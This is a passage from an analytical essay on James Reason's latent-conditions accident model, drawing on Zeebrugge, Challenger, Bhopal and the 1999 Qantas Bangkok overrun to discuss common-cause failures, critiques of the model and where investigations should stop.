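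The list may still be useful without a valid total. Carthey's paper recommended comparing the answers of people at different levels of the same institution. If the directors believe that staff can report errors without fear and the nurses believe they cannot, the hospital has learned something important whatever its score.

### How far the analogy holds

The medical comparison is right that major accidents in defended systems have many causes, most of them weak by themselves, and that some of these causes last for years without doing harm. There is also some evidence for general signs of health. Reason cited a 1983 work by Kjellén, which compared safe and unsafe companies that were alike in other respects. Top managers' concern with safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by an effective safety information system. Both signs can be assessed without predicting a particular accident.

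The word "pathogen" is misleading because it implies something bad that ought to be removed. The Herald's undivided vehicle deck helped to sink the ship, but it also made it quick to load. Eastern's habit of leaving ready-assembled detectors in the foreman's office was sensible on most nights, but because of it two mechanics never learned to fit the seals. Bacteria that help digestion in the gut but can infect the bladder would be a better comparison than a virus. An inspector who looks only for bad decisions will miss reasonable ones that become dangerous in the wrong place.

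Organisations also have no agreed normal values. Doctors know which blood pressures are dangerous because researchers measured thousands of people and followed them for years to see who fell ill. Major accidents are too rare to make a similar study of organisations easy, and hospitals and ferry companies have few measurements in common. People can even disagree about whether a sign is good or bad. At least a third of the managers in the airline study took a senior safety post that reports directly to the chief executive as evidence of commitment. Others thought it showed the chief executive handing the responsibility to somebody else.

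## How a decision becomes a gap in the defences

Reason's medical metaphor did not explain how a decision made in an office could lead to a ship being at sea with an open door. To explain this, he used five elements of production he had taken from John Wreathall: decision makers, line management, preconditions, productive activities and defences. In his 1990 article, Reason drew them as planes, one behind another, and asked how a poor decision at one end could lead to an accident at the other.

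### From the boardroom to the deck

The decision makers are the designers of the system and its senior executives. Executives set the goals for production and safety, and they divide money, equipment, people and time between the two. Reason assumed some of the decision makers' choices would prove wrong even in the best-run organisation. He therefore worried less about preventing bad decisions than about making sure somebody notices and corrects their effects.

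He also expected the mistakes to favour production. Money spent on production brings a fairly certain return, and managers see the results quickly. The return on safety spending is uncertain because chance plays a large part in accidents, and managers may get no persuasive evidence of it until there is a disaster. They can also misread the evidence they do get. If executives blame a poor safety record on careless operators and reassure themselves with a list of the safety devices already installed, they won't look for the real remedy and may well make another bad decision.

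Line managers run the departments that carry out these decisions, and a decision takes a different form in each one. In operations, it may become too few staff, poor schedules, inadequate procedures or unsafe assignments. Training may send out people without the necessary skills or knowledge, maintenance may plan badly and do shoddy work, and purchasing may buy defective equipment. Reason wrote that all these faults played a significant part in Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1987 fire at King's Cross underground station in London, but he did not say which fault contributed to which disaster.

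Preconditions are the things work requires before it starts, including reliable, suitable equipment and people who are skilled, alert, knowledgeable and motivated. By this stage the poor decision has produced a state of mind or body, such as hurry, fatigue or ignorance of a hazard. Reason called these states psychological precursors and classed them as latent, because an officer in a hurry has not yet done anything wrong. He did not trace all of them to management. People also bring their own liability to error and stress to work, so some staff would be tired or distracted even if the board made no poor decisions.

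Productive activities are the work itself, where a precursor may become an unsafe act. The kind of act depends on the task and the hazards present at the time. The same hurry might lead one officer to skip a check and another to misread an instrument.

Defences come last, and they stop most unsafe acts from doing damage. A poor decision at this level leaves a safeguard missing, broken or easy to switch off. Besides physical barriers, Reason wanted more use of psychological defences, his term for procedures that help people notice and recover from their own errors.

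At least two decisions by the Herald's managers affected this sequence, at different points. The pressure to sail early left the crew short of time and helped to produce a missed check. The refusal to install indicator lights did not affect what the crew did below, but it left the master without a safeguard that would have told him about their omission.

### Types, tokens and "tokenism"

Reason argued that management faults and the precursors they produce have a many-to-many relation, so an investigator can't simply work backwards from a precursor to a single fault. Poor training can produce ignorance of the system, a mistaken view of the hazards, low motivation, a high workload and undue time pressure. Undue time pressure can also come from poor scheduling, inadequate procedures or bad maintenance. An investigator who finds a crew short of time therefore still has to find out which department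 or departments caused it.

He described these transformations using a distinction between types and tokens. The word "teapot" has six letters but only five different ones, because the *t* occurs twice. A philosopher would say it contains six tokens of five types. Reason credited Patrick Hudson, of the University of Leiden, with first applying the distinction to the causes of accidents.

Deficient training is a failure type, and its tokens are the specific defects it leaves in individual people. If an airline trains its mechanics badly, one may not know how long to run an engine when checking for leaks, another may underestimate the danger of a missing seal, and a third may work so slowly that he is always behind. Each of these tokens then acts as a type at the next level down. The first mechanic, for example, may pass a leaking engine this week and a different one next month. Better training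 could, in principle, remove all of these defects and the errors they lead to, whereas a reprimand for this week's engine removes very little.

Reason called the second kind of remedy "tokenism", meaning a focus on preventing particular unsafe acts from recurring. He thought it futile because a single precursor can provoke an almost unlimited variety of acts, most of them unforeseeable and some "quite bizarre". He made an exception for recognisable categories of unsafe act, such as failing to wear protective equipment, which a targeted programme can reduce. The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that the chance of an identical accident is already extremely low, because the mixture of latent failures in a system is always changing. He adds that remedies aimed at the last event usually make the system more complicated and so create new ways for it to fail.

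Some accidents do recur, however. Eastern had 12 incidents with its seals and detectors before Flight 855, and hospitals had 13 fatal cases of drugs mistakenly injected into the spinal canal. A narrow remedy can be well worth having in such cases. An indicator light on the Herald's bridge would also have been a narrow remedy, but Reason would not have called it tokenism. He thought some unsafe acts were inevitable, so he wanted defences as well as better working conditions. His criticism applies better to the suspension of the officers, which could not prevent errors by other tired crews.

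### Challenger and the direct route

In the 1990 drawing, a bad decision seems to reach the defences only through the people doing the work. But Reason wrote in the text that latent failures could also lie "in the defences themselves". According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he corrected the drawing in a 1993 version by adding a separate path from management straight to the defences. By then he had studied many accident reports, including those on Challenger, and had found that a catastrophe could happen without any active error. He later wrote that unsafe acts at the sharp end were "not essential – though common" in creating gaps.

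The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Pressure at ignition opened a tiny gap in the joints between the sections of its booster rockets, and the O-rings failed to seal the gap against the hot gas inside. Leveson pointed out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that there had been warnings. On earlier flights gas had blown past the rings and eroded them, and engineers had raised concerns about how the rings would behave in cold weather. People in the programme had also introduced a new putty and new leak checks without properly verifying that the joints remained safe.

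In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) observed that no unsafe act by either crew contributed to the loss of Challenger or of Columbia, the shuttle destroyed in 2003. He attributed both losses to management decisions made before launch. Better training or more rest for the crews would have made no difference, because their actions had not caused the defences to fail.

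On the direct route, latent conditions defeat the defences without any error at the front line, but human error is still involved. Hopkins gave Challenger as an example, so for him the managers' decisions belong among the latent conditions. Their approval of the launch is the hardest of these decisions to describe as dormant, because they gave it only a day before the flight. Someone who regards the launch, rather than the flight, as the hazardous process could treat the managers as its operators. On that view, the managers committed an unsafe act under working conditions of their own, and Challenger followed the ordinary route. The crew made no error on either view, and the accident's route depends on whom the investigator counts as the front line.

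A single decision can also take both routes. A cut to the maintenance budget may leave mechanics short of time, so they make more errors, and leave an alarm broken, so nobody notices the errors. The defences then weaken just when people rely on them most.

### Four defences with a weakness in common

As an invented example, suppose a plant has four defences against a hazard, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all four fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in 10,000.

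A latent condition could affect all four defences, such as a staff shortage that sometimes leaves nobody with time to do a proper check. In this example, the condition is present 5% of the time, and while it lasts each defence fails half the time instead of a tenth of the time. The defences are otherwise still independent.

| Latent condition | Share of the time | Each defence fails | All four fail together |
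|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 95% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Present | 5% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Overall | 100% | 12% | 0.32% |

Overall, all the defences fail together 0.32% of the time (95% of 0.01% plus 5% of 6.25%), or about once in 310. An engineer who knew only that each defence failed 12% of the time on average, and assumed the failures were independent, would calculate 0.12⁴, or about once in 4,800. The true rate is about 15 times higher.

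About 97% of the joint failures happen during the 5% of the time when the plant is short of staff, so some obvious improvements help less than expected. Halving each defence's ordinary failure rate from 10% to 5%, without changing the rate during shortages, lowers the joint rate only from 0.322% to 0.313%. Adding a fifth defence of the same kind cuts the joint rate by about half, although it would cut it to a tenth if the defences were independent. Ending the staff shortage lowers the joint rate to 0.01%.

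The danger is also hard to see in ordinary records. Any two of the defences fail together 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.44% if they failed independently. Over 300 inspections, that means about seven joint failures instead of about four, and a safety manager could easily blame the difference on bad luck. The discrepancy becomes obvious only when all four defences fail, which means an accident has already happened.

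If the shortage affected only two of the four defences, the joint rate would be 0.022%, roughly a fifteenth of the rate when all four are affected. This is a reason to use different kinds of defences, so that no single weakness disables them all. Challenger's joints had a backup O-ring behind the first, but both were made of the same material and both were cold. The shortage example also casts doubt on Reason's assumption that the likelihood of an accident depends on the number of latent conditions, because one that weakens four defences can be more dangerous than several that weaken one each.

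### Is the account linear?

In 2000, Reason redrew his planes as slices of Swiss cheese for medical readers. The holes represent weaknesses, and an arrow passes through wherever they line up. The picture became very popular, and his critics focused on it.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sorted accident models into families according to how they treat causes. In simple linear models, one event leads to the next. In complex linear models, which he also called epidemiological, latent conditions combine with unsafe acts. In systemic models, causes and effects act on one another over time. He put Reason's model in the complex linear family and argued that it directs people towards strengthening barriers. Sidney Dekker, who also writes on safety, agreed that the model was linear and thought it encouraged people to check the quality of each part of an organisation separately, without looking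 at how the whole was behaving.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was harsher, calling the model "simply another version of Heinrich's Domino Model" in a passage quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze. H. W. Heinrich was an early writer on industrial safety who in 1931 compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes, beginning with a worker's ancestry and social environment and ending with an injury. Leveson objected that Reason's version assumed the barriers were independent, left it partly to chance whether the holes lined up, and treated an operator's unsafe act as the final event. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes*, from a 2016 course that taught her approach, add that the model ignores failures with a common cause and does not explain why events occurred. In slides for a talk in Norway, Leveson illustrated this kind of account with a ferry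 accident, listing a deckhand who did not close the doors, a captain in a hurry, a bosun who did not check, and then the capsize.

Her own model treats safety as a matter of control. Somebody has to enforce certain constraints, such as the rule that lorry drivers must not drive without enough sleep. After an accident, the investigator asks why the people and arrangements responsible for the constraint failed to enforce it.

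Larouzee and Le Coze replied that the critics had attacked only the cheese picture and neglected Reason's other versions. A 1995 version had double-headed arrows for feedback and described an accident as a loss of control over risks, which is close to Leveson's own language, although Reason soon dropped it. They also pointed out that the last event in his model is the accident, not the unsafe act. They considered the model systemic because it covers the whole organisation up to its senior managers. They suggested that academic reputation and the market for safety consultancy had encouraged some of the criticism. That may be true, but Reason and Wreathall sold consultancy too, and a critic's motives do not show whether the criticism is right.

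Hopkins gave a better argument against the comparison with dominoes. In Heinrich's row, the fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the rest, but when one of Reason's barriers fails, the next will normally hold. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Reason had already called causes "necessary but singly insufficient" in 1990, so the comparison is wrong about his article. Dekker's comparison with Newton fails for a similar reason. He claimed that Newton's third law leads people to expect a great effect to have an equally great cause, and he saw the cheese model as an expression of that thinking. Hopkins answered that a light pull on a trigger can kill someone without breaching Newton's laws.

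The complaint that the model does not explain why people err also applies only to the picture. Most of the 1990 article is about the causes of front-line errors, beginning with how executives divide their budgets. Reason also allowed that the trigger could be a technical fault or an unusual state of the system rather than an operator.

A more serious problem is that Reason's account suggests defences fail independently, although he never wrote this. He wrote that an isolated act has a "vanishingly small" chance of getting through all the layers of a well-protected system, and he described accidents as conjunctions of "diverse causal sequences". He did not work out what happens when one latent failure weakens several layers, as in the example above. His own idea of failure types would have led him to this question, since poor training weakens every safeguard that depends on trained people.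 Hopkins acknowledged that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he held that this was "not the fault of the model". It is still a gap in the model, because someone who followed the 1990 article could inspect each defence carefully without asking which of them share a weakness.

The criticism that the model is linear is partly right about the article. Reason's planes are arranged in order, and the effects of decisions pass through them from the top of the organisation to the bottom. He also described a cycle in which executives blame operators for a bad record, miss the remedy and then make bad decisions again. A second diagram had loops that carry accident reports and audits back to managers, but he meant them as tools for managing safety. His account of how an accident develops still runs in one direction.

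James Reason said least about gradual change. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, on whom Leveson relied, argued that major accidents often happen because people under pressure to cut costs move step by step towards the edge of what is safe, rather than because independent failures coincide. Leveson's example was the pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, where a gas leak in 1984 caused what she called the worst industrial accident in history. Over time the company had stopped using refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. No single decision made the plant dangerous, but together they meant that almost any slip would have been enough to cause a major accident.

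Reason would have accepted much of this. He wrote of an "insidious accumulation" of delayed failures, and he described the same pressure when he explained why production takes priority over safety. But he pictured each latent failure as staying unchanged until a trigger occurs. If he was right, an inspector who finds and repairs the weaknesses has made the plant safer for some time, whereas on Rasmussen's view the pressure will keep wearing away one safeguard after another until somebody changes the budget or the incentives.

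Accidents in which no part fails are even harder for Reason's theory to explain. Leveson described one at a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day, just after a catalyst had been added to the reactor and the computer had begun to increase the flow of cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow at its current low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Reason could have called the instruction a latent failure and the low-oil signal its trigger, but an inspector who tested the alarm, the computer and the cooling system separately would have found them all working.

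## From latent failures to latent conditions

The reactor's programmers followed an instruction that the controls should be held still until somebody had found the fault. This cautious rule would have done no harm on most days, so "failure" is an awkward word for it. But in 1990 "latent failure" was Reason's only term for a weakness that an earlier decision had left in a system. He later replaced it with "latent condition", withdrawing the claim that the people who make such decisions have failed.

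### The change of wording

Reason presented his medical metaphor at a World Bank workshop in 1988, where, according to Larouzee and Le Coze, he distinguished between active and latent errors. He kept those terms in *Human Error* (1990), whose seventh chapter is titled *Latent errors and systems disasters*. His article of the same year gives almost the same definition but uses the term "latent failures". *The Identification of Latent Organizational Failures in Complex Systems* (Reason, 1993) also uses "failures", although Larouzee and Le Coze give his term for that year as "latent errors". He probably treated the two as interchangeable. He replaced both with "latent conditions" in his 1997 book for safety practitioners, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, and used the new term again in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

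Larouzee and Le Coze attribute the change to advice from John Wreathall, the engineer who had supplied the five-part description of productive systems. Wreathall argued that a decision could create a latent condition without being an error itself. The evidence for his influence is his own recollection, in an interview he gave in October 2014, some seventeen years after the book. His account is plausible, since he and James Reason had run a consultancy together since the early 1990s. Their clients, who included British Airways, may well have preferred to hear about conditions rather than failures, but the reason Wreathall gave was one of principle.

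The older usage is still current. *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), treats the two terms as synonyms and defines both as "less apparent failures of organization or design". Its example is a hospital that owns several types of infusion pump, which makes programming errors more likely. The entry also credits Reason with coining "active" and "latent" for errors, though both of his 1990 texts cite a 1984 work by Rasmussen and Pedersen for the distinction.

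### Decisions that need not be mistaken

In 1990, Reason assumed that latent failures came mainly from "the errors of high-level decision makers". Ten years later, he wrote that the decisions behind latent conditions "may be mistaken, but they need not be", and that every strategic decision could introduce pathogens into the system. Executives with perfect judgement would therefore still create some latent failures on the later view, rather than hardly any, as the 1990 view implies.

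The first view already had problems in 1990. Reason expected even the best-run organisations to make some decisions that later proved wrong, and such decisions can be sensible when they are made. His definition of error also requires a plan to miss its intended outcome. If executives cut a maintenance budget to save money and the cut does save money, their plan has succeeded. They may have been reckless, but "latent error" is the wrong description of what they did. The missing maintenance is also a state of the plant rather than an act.

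The more important reason for the change is that resources are limited. When a manager gives money, staff or time to one part of an organisation, another part goes without and is weaker than it might have been. In an invented example, a hospital can afford one extra nurse on a surgical ward, for either the evening or the night shift. Last year 40 drug errors reached patients in the evenings and 10 at night. The manager expects an extra nurse to prevent about half the errors on either shift.

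| Where the extra nurse works | Evening errors | Night errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Nights | 40 | 5 | 45 |

The manager chooses evenings. This is the right choice unless errors at night are more than four times as harmful as errors in the evening, and nothing in the hospital's records suggests that they are. One nurse therefore still works alone at night. Months later, two patients deteriorate at three in the morning. The nurse hurries and misreads a dose, no colleague is there to check it, and one of the patients dies.

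The night staffing was a latent condition because it was in place long before that night and needed a further event to do harm. It did harm by hurrying the nurse and leaving nobody to catch the error. Yet the manager's decision was sound and had its intended effect.

If investigators treat the staffing as a failure, the obvious correction is to move the extra nurse to nights. On the figures above, this would add 15 errors a year. One death is weak evidence that night errors are unusually dangerous, and hindsight bias (the tendency to judge a known outcome as having been foreseeable) would make it look stronger. A better response would be to keep the staffing decision and reduce its side effects, perhaps with a pump that blocks doses above a set limit, or by having a nurse on the next ward check dangerous drugs.

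A sound decision can also go out of date. The manager's staffing choice was reasonable when it was made, but if the ward begins to take sicker patients at night, it is unreasonable never to review it.

### Blame under the new term

"Latent failure" contains an accusation. An investigator who used it could trace a sailor's error to a latent failure, and the latent failure, by Reason's assumption, to an error by senior managers. Blame would then pass from the deck to the boardroom before anyone had examined what the board knew or what its alternatives were. With "latent condition", the investigator can record that the night staffing contributed to the death and ask separately whether the manager chose badly. (What should happen to someone who did choose badly is a further question.)

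The neutral word "condition" covers both the invented hospital's staffing and Townsend's refusal to fit indicator lights, and it hides the difference between them. The hospital manager weighed two risks and took the smaller, while Townsend's managers turned down a cheap remedy that their own captains had asked for. Readers of a list of latent conditions can't tell these cases apart unless the investigator also judges each decision, and a company's lawyers may prefer to have that judgement left out.

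Reason also left the term "active failures" unchanged. Front-line staff therefore still commit *failures*, even when they have acted sensibly on what they knew, while managers and designers leave *conditions*, even when they have been negligent. In his 2000 article, for example, Reason wrote that the Chernobyl operators "wrongly violated plant procedures", whereas designers' decisions need not be mistaken. But one of the reactor's designers had known about the dangerous control rods and left them as they were. Reason was not trying to condemn operators, since he said in the same article that the vast majority of unsafe acts are not egregious. Still, a consistent vocabulary would use either a neutral word for both or a critical word for both.

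People still looked for culprits after the wording changed. In *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (2004), Young, Shorrock and colleagues criticized a "tenacious and dogmatic search for latent conditions" in transport investigations. Larouzee and Le Coze quote their warning that such an investigation could become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was an ordinary human error. Reason himself had wondered in 1997 whether investigators were looking too far from the event.

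### If every organisation has them

A more basic objection than the complaint about dogmatic searching is that every organisation may have latent conditions. Reason wrote in 1990 that all systems have a certain number of pathogens. According to *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Advanced Safety Management*, he said in 1997 that latent conditions are present in all organisations. If so, safe ferry companies have them as well as dangerous ones, and an investigator is bound to find some after any accident.

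The objection defeats the explanation that an accident happened because the organisation had latent conditions, which is like explaining a house fire by saying that the house contained things that burn. It does not defeat an explanation that names a particular condition, since all houses contain something flammable but few have oily rags beside the boiler. The remaining problem is how to tell when a particular condition explains an accident and when it was merely present. Philosophers have worked on this problem under the heading of causes and conditions.

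The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave an influential account of causation in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). Suppose investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not enough by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. Together these conditions were enough, but the others would not have been enough without the short circuit. The house could also have burned in other ways, for example if somebody had knocked over a lighted stove. Mackie called a factor like the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

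Reason's phrase "necessary but singly insufficient" describes the part a latent condition plays in a particular accident. Other accidents can happen without that condition, so removing it may not prevent them. Indicator lights would probably have saved the Herald on 6 March, but they would not protect a ferry whose cargo shifts in a storm.

Mackie's formula also rules some things out, such as the Herald's excess weight, which was not a necessary part of the combination that sank her. But it lets in too much, such as the sea, which the capsize also needed. To deal with this, Mackie argued that every causal question has a background, which he called a causal field, and that nothing in the background can be the answer. One of his examples was a man with skin cancer. If we ask why he has it now when he did not before, his exposure to radiation may be the cause. If we ask why he developed it when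 other men with the same exposure did not, radiation cannot be the answer, because all the men being compared were exposed.

So a factor explains an accident only in comparison with some case where the factor was different. The Herald's story has several such comparisons:

| Factor | Did the capsize need it? | Comparison in which it makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant bosun asleep | Yes | The same ship's sailings with the doors shut |
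| No indicator lights | Probably | A similar ferry with lights on the bridge |
| Undivided vehicle deck | Probably | A ship with walls to hold back the water |
| Ship over her permitted weight | No | None |
| Sea water | Yes | None of any use to a ferry company |

A different comparison gives a different answer. If Peter Snape was right that the Herald had once before set out with her bow doors open, the open doors cannot explain why she capsized this time but not the earlier time. Something else must have differed, perhaps how low her bow was or how fast she was going. Both comparisons are legitimate, and much of the disagreement between the person approach and the system approach comes from people making different ones.

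Two legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, offered another test in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that people call whatever departs from the normal course the cause, and treat the rest as mere conditions. Oxygen is a condition of most fires, but if a factory keeps oxygen out of a process and a fire starts because some gets in, the oxygen is the cause. They also saw that the choice depends on who is asking. For example, when a man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion, his wife may blame the parsnips, while his doctor blames the ulcer and regards the meal as the occasion for the attack. The doctor's answer is close to Reason's, since an ulcer is a lasting weakness that various meals could expose.

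For latent conditions, it is hard to say what counts as "normal". If it means what most organisations do, a weakness common to a whole industry could never be a cause. Undivided vehicle decks were standard on ferries like the Herald, but they were still dangerous. Hart and Honoré also counted departures from a duty or an established practice as abnormal, so a gardener who neglects to water the flowers causes their death, while a passer-by who doesn't water them does not. This test suits a court, but it would bring back the problem that Wreathall's change of wording was meant to solve. The hospital manager neglected no duty, so having only one nurse on the night shift would count as a mere condition rather than a cause, even though a second nurse might well have caught the dose.

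It seems better, then, to take the comparison from Mackie and leave duty out of the explanation. A latent condition explains an accident if the accident depended on it and if it made the difference between what happened and a realistic alternative that the investigator has specified. Whether anyone ought to have chosen that alternative is a separate question. An industry-wide weakness can therefore explain an accident, because the alternative may be a design that nobody has yet adopted. But "the company was short of money" usually explains very little until someone says what more money would have bought.

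Investigators often find it hard to show that an accident depended on a condition. Nobody can rerun the night with two nurses on duty, and the second might have been just as busy. The invented plant with four defences could have an accident without a staff shortage, but the shortage made one about 600 times more likely while it lasted. Evidence about such conditions has to come from comparing rates, such as those of drug errors on wards with one nurse and on similar wards with two. An investigator with only one death to study can say that lone working probably contributed, but not much more.

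Hollnagel and Macleod, in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, argue that an investigator has to know why work normally goes well before explaining why it went badly. People adjust to the time and resources they have, often by giving up some thoroughness for speed, and these adjustments are useful but approximate. The night nurse had presumably worked alone many times without a fatal error. Perhaps a friend on the next ward usually came over to check the dangerous doses, and that night the friend was on holiday. The lone shift would still be a latent condition, but that night would have differed from the others because it lacked a safeguard that did not appear on any roster.

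## How far back an investigation should go

The night nurse in the hypothetical hospital worked alone because the hospital's budget covered only one extra nurse. Somebody set that budget for reasons that had earlier causes. An investigator could follow this chain into the health ministry and on into the history of taxation without reaching a natural end.

Accidents also have many causes at each step, so Dekker (2017) concluded in *The Field Guide* that there is no root or primary cause. Investigators still have to finish, so they always apply some stop rule, which determines when they stop looking for earlier causes. Because they seldom state this rule, readers can't tell whether they left out an earlier cause because it didn't matter or because nobody looked for it.

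### Where analysts usually stop

In *Event analysis and the problem of causality* (1990), Jens Rasmussen observed that in practice analysts work backwards from an accident until they reach an abnormal event that they recognise as the kind of thing that goes wrong and know how to cure. He called such a stop rule "pragmatic".

The Federal Aviation Administration followed this pattern when it blamed mechanics for Eastern Air Lines' faulty oil seals. A mechanic's carelessness is an abnormal but familiar cause, and regulators know how to respond to it.

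Where a rule of this kind stops an investigation depends on the analyst as well as on the accident. A training manager will recognise poor training, and a metallurgist will recognise a cracked part. The rule also leads analysts to overlook routine practices, and many latent conditions are routine practices. Eastern's mechanics signed night after night for seals they hadn't fitted, so nobody at the airline would have seen the practice as abnormal until the engines failed.

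### The overrun at Bangkok

On the night of 23 September 1999, a Qantas Boeing 747 with 410 people on board ran off the end of a runway at Bangkok. The first officer was flying. The crew had chosen the landing configuration that Qantas had preferred since December 1996: flap setting 25 rather than the fuller 30, and reverse thrust at idle power only. (Flaps extend from the wings and let an aircraft fly more slowly. Reverse thrust directs the engines' airflow forwards to help it stop.)

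Controllers had warned the crew of a thunderstorm and heavy rain, with visibility of at least 4 kilometres. Nobody told them that a weather observation seven minutes before the landing had put visibility at 1,500 metres, or that another Qantas flight had just abandoned its approach. At about 200 feet they flew into very heavy rain and drifted above the proper path. They crossed the start of the runway at 76 feet and 169 knots, both within company limits but above the ideal height of 44 feet and the target speed of 154 knots.

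At about 10 feet the captain told the first officer to go around, meaning to give up the landing and climb away. As the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, the main wheels touched down a kilometre along the runway. The captain pulled the levers back without saying anything. In the confusion none of the pilots selected reverse thrust or noticed that it was missing. The tyres were riding on a film of water, which cut braking to about a third of normal. The aircraft ran off the end at 88 knots and stopped with its nose on a perimeter road. Nobody reported a serious injury.

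Thailand delegated the inquiry to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates to improve safety and does not determine blame. Its team interviewed the crew, about 40 other people at Qantas and six at the regulator, CASA, and 240 of the airline's 747-400 pilots answered a questionnaire. In the ATSB's *Boeing 747-438, VH-OJH, Bangkok, Thailand, 23 September 1999* (2001), the investigators traced the overrun back through four levels:

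- The crew did not consider that water might have built up on the runway, flew the approach inaccurately, cancelled the go-around and omitted reverse thrust.
- Qantas had given its pilots deficient procedures and training for wet runways.
- Managers had introduced flaps 25 and idle reverse to save money on brakes, thrust reversers and noise charges at Sydney airport. They meant to keep safety at the same level but never made a proper risk assessment.
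- CASA had deficient rules for such runways and deficient surveillance of airlines.

The investigators also listed the wet runway as an active failure, although in Reason's terms rain is a local trigger.

The investigators could have gone further and examined the politics of Sydney's noise charges, which presumably exist because people live near the airport. They also followed some lines of inquiry further than others. Their lists of significant failures include none by the Bangkok controllers, although the crew lacked the latest weather report. Perhaps that report would have made no difference to the crew, but the bureau also had much better access to Qantas and CASA than to Thai air traffic control, which may have affected where it looked.

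The long search had practical results. Qantas told the bureau in December 2000 that it had corrected, or was correcting, every deficiency, and Paul Phelan, an aviation journalist, reported that the airline had doubled the size of its safety department and overhauled its training. Some of the changes had begun before the accident, however, so the inquiry did not prompt all of them.

### The cancelled go-around

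Young and colleagues, who complained of a dogmatic search for latent conditions, used the Bangkok accident as their main example. For them, the critical event was the captain's reversal of his own order to go around, about four seconds after he gave it. The investigators accepted that pilots should not reverse a decision to go around, yet they described the captain's action as "considered", a description for which Young and colleagues could see no grounds. They argued that the reversal went against his training and experience and "precipitated the whole event", and that once we accept it was irrational, "none of the latent failures are relevant".

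John Faulkner, one of the four, had retired as Qantas's manager of flight safety. He knew the airline better than most critics did and had more reason to defend it, but that doesn't settle the argument.

The ATSB found that with flaps 30 the aircraft approaches more slowly, and that most Qantas pilots would have found its speed and touchdown point easier to control. The captain ordered the go-around after a high, fast approach, so a different procedure might well have spared him the decision. The ATSB judged that with flaps 30 and full reverse thrust, the crew "would most probably" have avoided the overrun.

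This judgement is less secure than it looks, because it assumes that the crew would have used full reverse thrust. On the night they forgot reverse thrust altogether, partly because of the confusion over the go-around, and a crew with a better standard procedure could have forgotten it too. The argument about the flaps is stronger, because a slower aircraft that touches down nearer the right place has more runway left, however confused its pilots are.

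The overrun therefore probably depended on both the captain's action and the company's procedure. If he had let the go-around continue, there would very likely have been no accident, but that doesn't make the procedure irrelevant, any more than a sleeping assistant bosun makes indicator lights irrelevant. The critics have a better case when they say the inquiry should have concentrated on why the captain changed his mind, perhaps because of stress, fatigue or panic. But an investigator who suspects fatigue will ask about the captain's working hours, which airlines and regulators influence, so calling his action irrational would not have limited the investigation to the cockpit for long.

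### Three other places to stop

Rasmussen described a habit. An investigator who wants a deliberate rule could choose from at least three.

One rule is to stop where nobody can act, since a finding that nobody can use will not prevent an accident. A pilot can't rewrite the landing procedure, Qantas can't rewrite the regulations, and CASA can't cut grooves in a Thai runway, but in each case somebody else can. The ATSB even addressed American and European regulators, because their design standards had not forbidden Boeing to put parts of the 747's main and backup cabin communication systems in the same easily damaged place. Somebody can act on nearly everything except the weather, so this rule allows a very long search. It also leaves out the rain, without which the aircraft would not have overrun the runway.

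One rule is to stop at the organization's boundary. This gives the investigator a clear limit before the inquiry begins, and one set of managers has the authority to make the repairs. But an accident's causes may lie outside the organization. If Qantas had bought its pilot training from another firm, the rule would have excluded the same weakness in the same lessons. At Zeebrugge, it would have excluded the government's failure to require indicator lights on every ferry, which Channon set out to correct.

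One possible rule is to stop where the counterfactual link to the accident grows too weak. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The further back a factor lies, the more of these claims must be true for a change in it to have prevented the accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that flaps 30 and full reverse had a 90% chance of preventing the overrun, that the crew had an 80% chance of using them if Qantas had made them standard for wet runways, and that a proper risk assessment had a 70% chance of leading Qantas to do so. The risk assessment would then have prevented the overrun with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. If better regulation had a 40% chance of producing that assessment, its chance of preventing the overrun would be about 20%, unless it could also have helped in some other way.

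Most links in a causal chain look strong by themselves, so investigators who check only that each cause probably led to the next can trace an accident a long way back without noticing how little the first cause had to do with it. They also need to estimate how strongly the first cause is connected to the accident across the whole chain.

The ATSB made one such estimate about CASA, the regulator, which in 1998 and 1999 had fallen seriously short of its planned surveillance of Qantas flight operations. The investigators thought more of this surveillance would probably not have revealed the deficiencies, because the audits examined the end products of the system and not how the airline made decisions. The counterfactual rule would therefore exclude the missing audits. It might include the lack of a different kind of audit, but only if somebody could show that such an audit would have revealed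 the problems with the landing procedure.

This rule's weakness is that it needs a threshold, and no fact about runways determines whether it should be 50% or 20%.

### Reason's doubts about remote factors

In 1997 James Reason suggested that accident investigation might have come to focus too much on causes remote from the accident in time and place, though he still thought that finding and removing latent conditions was the best way to make a system safer. In the late 1990s he proposed judging each kind of factor, from the individual up to society, by how much it helped people to understand past accidents, predict future ones and prevent them. A factor can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, an airline's financial troubles may help to explain a bad decision but not to predict which accident will happen.

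By 2003 he had become more doubtful. In two conference talks that year, as Young and colleagues report them, he made five points about remote factors:

- They have little causal specificity, so the same factor could lead to many different outcomes.
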